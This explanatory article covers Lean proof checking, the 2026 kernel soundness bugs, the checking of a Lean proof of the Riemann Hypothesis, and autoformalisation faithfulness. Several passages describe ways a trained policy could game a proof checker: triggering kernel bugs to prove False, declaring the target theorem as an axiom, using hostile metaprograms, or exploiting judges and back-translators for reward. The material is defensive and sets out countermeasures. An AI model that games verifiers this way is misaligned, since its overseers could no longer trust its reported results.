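In a proof assistant, people or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every step. A proof that passes covers every case of the statement, unlike tests, which try a program only on chosen inputs.

Mathematicians want such checks partly because human referees cannot fully verify some proofs. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After four years of work, twelve referees were only 99% sure it was correct. Hales then began producing a version that a computer could check, which took from 2003 to 2014. Leonardo de Moura released Lean, the proof assistant used in much of the recent AI work on formal proofs, in 2015.

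### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers use types, such as "whole number" or "text", to limit what a value can be. Lean extends the idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and each proof as a term (an expression) of that type. A term of the type "p and q", for instance, is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. Lean can therefore check a proof by working out the term's type and confirming that it matches the statement.

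This three-line theorem states that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p":

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The statement is the part between the first colon outside the brackets and the `:=`. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are instructions for building the term. The first tactic assumes "p and q" and names its proof h. The second pairs the two halves of h in the opposite order. Together they build the term `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p".

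Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part of the software that decides whether a proof is valid.

1. It takes h to have the type p ∧ q.
2. It works out that h.right has the type q and h.left has the type p.
3. It concludes that the pair has the type q ∧ p, and the whole function the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p.
4. It compares this type with the theorem's statement and accepts the proof because they match.

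If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the pair would have the type p ∧ q, and Lean would reject the proof.

A more automated tactic, `grind`, can prove a + b = b + a by searching for a suitable term itself. Tactics can be long and complicated without making Lean unsound, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a fault in `grind` that in one case made it build an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected. Proof-carrying code also uses a simple checker, so nobody needs to trust the source of the proofs.

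### What people still have to trust

The kernel has to be correct, and so do the axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets authors treat related objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any type known to have one.

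An author can also declare new axioms, so a policy could declare the theorem it was asked to prove as an axiom, and the kernel would accept a proof that cites it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two other shortcuts. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the tactic `native_decide` leaves part of the check to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind both shortcuts, so a checker can reject any proof that uses more than the three standard axioms.

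Definitions are harder to check by machine. Mathlib defines division so that 1/0 equals 0, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type. This causes no contradiction, but a theorem about division may not mean what a reader expects when the divisor is zero. Each definition also relies on others, and the kernel can't check whether any of them captures the intended idea.

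The theorem's statement carries the same risk. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but the formal version only requires that for every n there is a larger number, not a larger prime. The proof "take n + 1" is then valid but shows nothing about primes. Translating problems faithfully is therefore a separate task.

### Training a prover

A prover is a model that writes formal proofs. RLVR can train one with the usual loop. The tasks are formal statements without proofs, and the kernel is the main part of the checker. The policy usually writes each attempt as a list of tactics. Lean runs the tactics, and the kernel accepts or rejects the resulting term. The training program also rejects attempts that change the statement, use forbidden axioms or exceed the time limit. Attempts that pass every check earn the reward.

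If each check takes ten seconds of processor time, checking 5.3 million attempts, the number in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, would take 1,000 processor cores about 15 hours.

This kind of training needs no stored answers, so it can include statements that nobody has proved, some of which may be false. With a sound checker, every attempt at a false statement fails unless the task also allows a disproof. Failed attempts waste computing power, but they don't reinforce errors as a wrong answer key would. Statements that are trivial by mistake are also a problem, because their proofs earn full reward but teach the policy very little.

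PutnamBench tests provers on problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for university students. The AI company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems, or 99.4%. In the same announcement, the company reported scores of 86% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 and 69% for a system called Hilbert.

All three figures come from Aleph's developer. Outsiders can easily confirm such a claim by running the kernel on the proofs, if they have them. But the announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or the computing power each system used, so the percentages can't be used to compare their efficiency. Only four problems remain unsolved, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress.

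### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

A Lean file can contain programs, called metaprograms, that run while Lean reads the file. They run in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile metaprogram can interfere with the kernel. The remedy is to export the finished terms to a plain data file, which can't run anything, and have a separate program check that file. Coding agents that can access their own tests pose a similar problem, with a similar remedy.

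The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, offers a tool called comparator for this purpose. Someone other than the proof's author writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs one or more kernels to check the exported proof.

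Checking a proof with several kernels guards against a bug in any one of them. Two independent kernels are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. If two kernels each missed one false proof in 1,000, and their faults were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But real kernels can share faults, because programmers sometimes copy parts of one kernel into another.

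### The kernel bugs of 2026

In Lean, `False` is a statement that should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. If a kernel bug let through a proof of `False`, a policy that learned to trigger the bug could "prove" any theorem and earn full reward on every task. This would be an extreme case of an exploitable false positive.

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to search for bugs of this kind. The search found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. But people found several bugs in Lean's kernel that summer.

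Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such programs already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The second bug, issue #14576, was more serious because comparator alone didn't stop it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

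In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain type definitions. Lean normally checks that part before a definition reaches the kernel, but a metaprogram could skip this step by sending a definition directly to the kernel. Lean's underlying logic was not at fault.

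Independent kernels gave only partial protection. Nanoda made the missing check, but a week-old version still accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the project had just fixed it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because Carneiro had adapted that part of its code from the official kernel.

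The false proof needed two different bugs, so the Lean developers reasonably concluded that independent kernels still work if people keep them up to date. But the case also shows that an AI-assisted author can combine bugs in two checkers in one proof. The one-in-a-million estimate would not apply to someone who deliberately looks for such combinations.

Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. An invalid proof that exploited one of the three could also pass comparator unless the user added an external checker such as nanoda.

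Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix for #14576, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. This is mildly reassuring about training. A policy is unlikely to find a construction as intricate as Kumar's by chance, but if it did, the reward would make it more likely to use the construction again. Not letting the policy write metaprograms can reduce this risk, and would have prevented it from exploiting either of the July bugs.

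### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Adding kernels makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. Breitner wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem.

Breitner began on 30 July with a different idea, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. This would have produced a certificate for each theorem without proving anything about the checker as a whole. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and he abandoned it.

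His later checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. It and a related checker, con-ron, are proved correct relative to set theory, so the guarantee depends on set theory being free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The guarantee addresses both programming mistakes and possible faults in Lean's logic, but it still depends on whatever checks the correctness proof. A proof about a program's code also doesn't normally cover the compiler or the computer that runs it, so those have to be trusted too. Con-leche is a Lean program, so if Lean's kernel alone had checked its correctness proof, a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through.

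### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much larger proof, of the Riemann Hypothesis, that he had developed with Claude. It was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to referee by reading, and he published no conventional paper with a full argument.

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers s with real part above 1 is the sum

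$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The places where it equals zero determine how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a smooth formula. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that, for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\; s \neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

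The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which are known zeros. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean requires the function to have a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

#### What the communities certified

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier for any proof "checked in Lean":

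1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid and doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean.

For the first criterion, the communities relied on a definition that was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised the theory of the zeta function and stated the hypothesis. Experts in both Lean and number theory had reviewed the statement, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which depends on closely related functions. Proving known theorems from a set of definitions is good evidence that the definitions mean what they were intended to mean.

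Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof, which met the second criterion. For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

Matching the visible line of the definition would not have been enough, because that line refers to the zeta function, and somebody could have altered that function's definition elsewhere in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled this out. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. He also found that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

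#### How long the checks took

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes when uncompressed. Sutherland's record shows how far each check had got by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement:

| Check | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules (source files) | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Official kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all | Finished at about 18:17 |
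| Nanoda, full export | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, full export | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all | Finished at about 21:55 |
| Official kernel, full export | Still running | On a single thread |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Statement and axioms matched; kernels still running | No final result yet |

If nanoda kept all 80 threads (computations run in parallel) busy, its check used about 37 hours of processor time. That is very little for a famous theorem, but no training run could use that much on each of millions of attempts.

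Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, but passed after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one of its type definitions. Sutherland correctly distinguished these refusals from rejections, since a checker that can't read a proof provides no evidence of whether it is valid. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof.

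Accounts differ on when the official kernel finished checking the full export. The communities' statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers that had examined the exported proof, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two runs of that kernel were unfinished on 22 November. The accounts may refer to separate runs started by different people. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every module individually and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

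Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had also helped write the proof. But the checking programs produced the verdicts, and Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

The main remaining worry about validity is that every checker might accept a false proof, as two accepted Kumar's in July. Understanding AI, a newsletter, observes that this would require all the checkers to have unnoticed bugs at the same time. The correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron make it even less likely, because they rule out the kind of mistake Kumar exploited.

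The communities certified the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's record also covers four other theorems in the library, including a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians sometimes use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about wider families of functions, which this proof doesn't settle.

#### A valid proof that nobody yet understands

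ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as saying that the proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. A kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not people can follow it, so training a policy only on the kernel's verdict doesn't reward it for writing clear proofs.

Mathematicians began explaining the proof at once. By 22 November, unwire.hk reported, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft introducing the proof's methods. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford had also announced another argument, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI assistance. Understanding AI reported the following week that mathematicians were still working through it.

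The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It expected the path from there to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and said its rules protect both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

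Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC the rules date from a "pre-AI era". The institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

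## Translating informal problems into formal statements

A proof assistant can check only formal statements, but most mathematical problems exist only in ordinary prose. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of prose into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. Experts reviewed the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before any proof existed, but training a prover takes far more statements than experts can review, so language models write most of them.

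If the translation is wrong, the original statement may be false even though the kernel accepts a proof of the formal version, or true even though the formal version has no proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case in which Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until then.

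### How valid Lean can change the meaning

Lean accepts all three of these proofs:

```lean
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl

example : (1 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 1

example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 2) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by omega
```

In Lean, ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at 0. A translator that writes ℕ where a problem means all integers can make a true claim false. For example, (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but over ℕ it fails for a = 3 and b = 5, because 3 − 5 is 0 and the left side is then 5. The same mistake can make a false claim provable. Lean can prove over ℕ that a − b is never negative, which is false for integers.

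Division by zero, which Lean defines as zero, causes similar trouble. Mathlib likewise defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a textbook claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The claim assumes that every matrix in the set is invertible, but the Lean translation left this out. The formal statement is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

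The third Lean example assumes that n is both below 2 and above 5, which is impossible. Any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses, so Lean would accept a proof that n = 7 and also a proof that n = 100. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, also had contradictory hypotheses. It required that no number smaller than N be a period, which the formal definition of a period made impossible.

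### Drafting and compiling a statement

Most translation systems work in three steps.

1. A language model reads the problem and writes a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Lean compiles the draft and checks that the types fit together. If it reports an error, the model can revise the draft.
3. A separate test estimates whether the compiled statement is faithful.

Some problems ask for an answer instead of stating a claim to prove, so someone must supply the answer before writing the formal statement. For example, "Determine the sum of k²/2^k over all positive k" becomes the claim that the sum is 6.

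Compiling a formal statement catches misspelled names and attempts to add a number to a set, but not a missing condition. It can also miss some misspelled names, because Lean's default settings treat some undeclared names as new variables. A statement with a mistyped name may then compile but mean something different. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off.

*Beyond Compilation* measures how many compiled statements are faithful, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passes if it compiles and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

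| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Compiler feedback raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but also the number that compiled and were not accepted, from 9 to 76. A model can remove a compiler error by changing the meaning of the condition that caused it. For the version with all three tools, human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors.

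The two newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and classed only four as translation errors. They attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. This evidence is limited because Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

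### Translating back and comparing

A quick way to test faithfulness is to have a second model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Shebzukhov (2026) used this comparison as a training reward in a Stanford student project, *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*. A small model turned each English text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the reward measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. GRPO training raised the average score on unseen problems from 0.51 to 0.67.

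The score can rise even if the translations don't improve. When the "Lean" output closely resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original problem, which earned a perfect reward. The same back-translator was used for both the training reward and the final score, so its mistakes wouldn't show up in the final score.

Even an accurate back-translator would miss some errors. The Lean expression a − b becomes "a minus b" in English whether a and b are integers or natural numbers. A back-translator might also add a condition that the formal statement lacks, because the theorem usually has it.

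### Proving equivalence to a trusted version

If a trusted formal version of the problem already exists, a program can check a new translation by trying to prove that the two statements imply each other. This works badly when both are provable, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. For example, Lean can prove that "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are equivalent by proving each one without using the other. A stronger prover makes the test less reliable because it can prove more unrelated statements equivalent in this way.

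Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, therefore restrict how one statement may turn into the other. Each step must be of one of four kinds:

- rearranging the logic, such as swapping the order of two conditions
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- adding a variable or filling one in
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of a conclusion

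Each direction requires a chain of such steps. The program checks the finished proof term to confirm that the proof used the starting statement.

Li and colleagues compared their program, SemantEq, with BEq+, an earlier equivalence test, on 1,303 pairs of statements. By their corrected labels, SemantEq accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the others. BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 4.2% of all the pairs it accepted were not equivalent. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none.

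A language model can find more of the proofs, but under two of four prompts it also proved both directions of the equivalence for about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs. A second program, which checked that each proof used only permitted steps, accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and 81% of 407 equivalent pairs.

The search takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop, so it could serve as a checker for training translators. But the trusted version has the same limits as an answer key. A translation that repeats the trusted version's mistakes will pass, and new problems don't have a trusted version.

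### LLM judges and trained critics

An LLM judge needs only the problem and its translation. The two judges in *Beyond Compilation* rarely accepted a bad translation. In a random sample of Aristotle's translations, human reviewers agreed with the judges on 44 of the 46 they passed, but on only 10 of the 13 they failed. Any two reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of cases.

A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

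$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% are. Training a translator that is already this good against the judge would mostly penalise correct statements written in unusual ways.

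*SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) uses a judge's score as a training reward. A translation that doesn't compile gets a reward of 0, and one that compiles gets the judge's score, between 0 and 1. With fresh training problems, this raised the share of translations judged faithful from 41.0% to 51.4% on Chinese university entrance problems. The same judge scored the final test, so some of the gain may reflect what that judge happens to score highly.

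One example comes from the 1962 Putnam competition. A set S of rational numbers is closed under addition and multiplication, and for every rational r, exactly one of three things is true: r is in S, −r is in S, or r is 0. The task is to prove that S is the set of positive rationals. A trained model translated "exactly one" as "at least one". The set of all rationals then meets every condition, so the formal statement is false. The judge flagged the omission but still gave the translation 0.5, which would have earned half the full reward. It also flagged the combining of the two closure conditions into one hypothesis, though this doesn't change the statement's meaning.

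Trainers can also build a specialised judge, called a critic. *CriticLean* (2025), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, describes critics trained with GRPO on 4,000 problems and their Lean translations, half of which were correct translations. A critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and its response has the right format. In the full system, a translator revises each draft in response to errors reported by the compiler and the critic. The project used this system to build a collection of 285,957 statements.

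*CriticLean* reports that its critics beat the open models it tested and many commercial ones on 500 labelled pairs. But 50 of the 250 incorrect pairs don't compile, so the compiler alone would have caught them. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors from a checklist into part of the training data, and a critic trained on these may miss other kinds of error. A translator trained against a critic could also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, as a policy did with the fine-tuned answer checker that accepted "{".

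### Trying to disprove the statement

A prover can test a translation by trying to prove its negation. If the prover succeeds, the formal statement is false, and if the original is known to be true, the translation must be wrong. In the Putnam example, the set of all rationals is enough to disprove the translation. The prover can also try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, which would expose conditions like "n < 2 and 5 < n".

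*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes how such tests helped to correct ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 university-level problems. The researchers read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran a prover to see whether its proofs exploited a mistake. After three rounds, they had found errors in 118 problems, or 32%.

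A disproof is harder to interpret if nobody knows whether the original problem is true. One problem in the ProverBench benchmark has two variables swapped in its English text, so even a faithful translation would be false. Disproof also can't detect a translation that is true but too weak, such as one that asks for a larger number instead of a larger prime. And a failed attempt to disprove a translation may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough.

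Testing special cases can catch some of the remaining errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer to try the definitions on simple examples and to prove or disprove special cases of each theorem. For example, if a definition of "prime" accepts 9, the reviewer can see the mistake without a proof of the full theorem.

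### Faults in published benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checks look for patterns such as division without a condition that the divisor isn't zero. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate of the fault.

These totals can't be turned into an error rate. They cover 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, so the same fault can count several times, and many findings are only warnings. Half of the 398 certified findings also come from one special case, axioms in ProverBench's files, which might let a prover cite the claim it is supposed to prove. FormalMath is a better guide to how common certified faults are, with 141 among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. That figure excludes mistranslations the automatic checks can't recognise.

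Language models can look for errors of meaning that these checks miss, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 labelled problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was better at noticing missing conditions than mistranslated ones.

Faulty statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified faults. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Correcting ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

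### Translating a proof as well as its statement

Checking an informal proof requires translating the proof as well as the problem statement, and the translation has to preserve any mistakes in the proof. If the translator silently corrects a mistake, Lean may accept the formal proof even though the original was wrong.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested how faithfully informal proofs are translated into Lean by altering the proofs. In one example, a proof derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, and they changed the 14 to 16. A faithful translation should keep the 16 so that Lean can expose the error. In other proofs, they reversed a symbol or deleted the justification for a step.

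The test covered seven models and 2,637 such changes, some made in the theorem statement instead of the proof. The models often restored the original content, especially when the change was in the proof. Rewording a correct proof without changing its mathematics also affected whether the models translated it correctly. An LLM judge assigned most of the labels, but deciding whether an output contains 14 or 16 is much easier than judging whether a whole statement is faithful.

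Training a translator mostly on correct proofs does little to teach it to preserve mistakes. If its reward depends on whether the formal proof compiles, it may even score higher by correcting them.

### Exercises for a prover and certificates for an answer

An unfaithful translation can still be useful for training a prover. If a translator drops the word "positive" from a problem, the result is a different problem, but the kernel can still check proofs of it. AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2025, trained on tens of millions of machine-generated formal statements. There were too many to check by hand, but they didn't all have to match their sources to be useful for training.

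Researchers sometimes alter statements on purpose. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) creates a variant of each of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems, to measure how changes affect provers' performance. Altered statements still need some filtering to remove those that are false or have contradictory hypotheses.

Certifying an answer to the original problem requires a faithful translation. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest prime above 20, which is 23. If the translation omits "smallest", Lean can accept a proof that 29 satisfies the formal statement, even though 29 is the wrong answer to the original problem.

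*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to certify answers during training without an answer key.

1. The policy makes eight attempts, and the training program picks the most common answer.
2. A translation model writes a formal statement that this answer is correct.
3. A prover tries to prove the statement in Lean.
4. If it succeeds, every attempt with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing.
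5. If it fails, the program slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the remaining answers that have the most support among themselves.

Chen and colleagues checked the verdicts of Lean and an LLM judge against the known answers to the training problems. Of the answers Lean certified, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. Lean certified 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

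About 15% of the certified answers were therefore wrong, even though each had a Lean proof. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the translation and the checks on it, not to the prover. The error rate would probably be higher on harder problems, where the most common answer is wrong more often.

The certificates were still good enough for training. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks for three models trained on 7,500 mathematics problems:

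| Source of the reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Lean proof of the most common answer | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| LLM judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Most common answer, unchecked | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |

When the program rewarded the most common answer even after Lean had failed to certify it, the largest model's average fell to 34.2%. With no reward in such cases, the average was 43.2%, so most of the benefit for that model came from not rewarding uncertified answers.

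Training can tolerate some wrong certificates because each has only a small effect on the policy. But for someone who needs the answer to one particular problem, a single wrong certificate can mean a wrong answer, and a 15% chance of error is much higher than people expect from a formal proof.

### Fields without formal definitions

A translator can state a theorem only if every concept in it has a formal definition. Mathlib already defined the zeta function, so stating the Riemann Hypothesis took only a few lines. In a field that the library doesn't cover, someone first has to define the objects, and often the concepts those definitions depend on.

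A model can write the missing definitions, but each one could contain a mistake that the kernel can't catch. Li and colleagues cite an expert review of one AI agent's formalisation, which found the agent weaker at choosing definitions than at completing proofs.

Definitions also change as the library grows. When ProofNet first appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", a closed set with no isolated points, so ProofNet wrote out the condition in full. A later version of ProofNet uses the definition Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean somebody must prove them equivalent before a theorem about one applies to the other. Library updates can also stop old statements from compiling or change what they mean, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that every benchmark specify its versions of Lean and Mathlib.

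## Program specifications that a machine can prove

A formal statement can also describe what a program should do, so that a proof of it covers every permitted input.

Such a specification has two main parts. The precondition is what must be true of the program's inputs, and the postcondition is what must then be true of its output. In Dafny and in Verus (a tool for Rust), programmers write both next to the code, and the software tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

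### From code to logical conditions

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate this with a method that looks for a number x in an array a. An equivalent version in Dafny is:

```dafny
method FirstPosition(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x
  ensures n == a.Length || a[n] == x
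{
  n := 0;
  while n < a.Length && a[n] != x
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x
  {
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions. Together they specify that n is the first position of x, or the length of the array if x is absent. The method has no preconditions, which would begin with `requires`, so it must work for every array.

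A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow it pass by pass. The programmer supplies loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The verifier then turns the method into logical conditions called proof obligations:

1. The invariants hold at the start, when n is 0.
2. If they hold for n, and a[n] is not x, they also hold for n + 1.
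3. If they hold and a[n] is x, the method can return n, because all three postconditions are true.
4. If they hold and the loop has reached the end of the array, the postconditions are true. Here n equals the length, and x is nowhere in the array.
5. The program never reads a position outside the array.
6. The loop stops, because the number of positions left to search shrinks on every pass.

An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers, arrays and other data, searches for values that would make each obligation false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds for every input.

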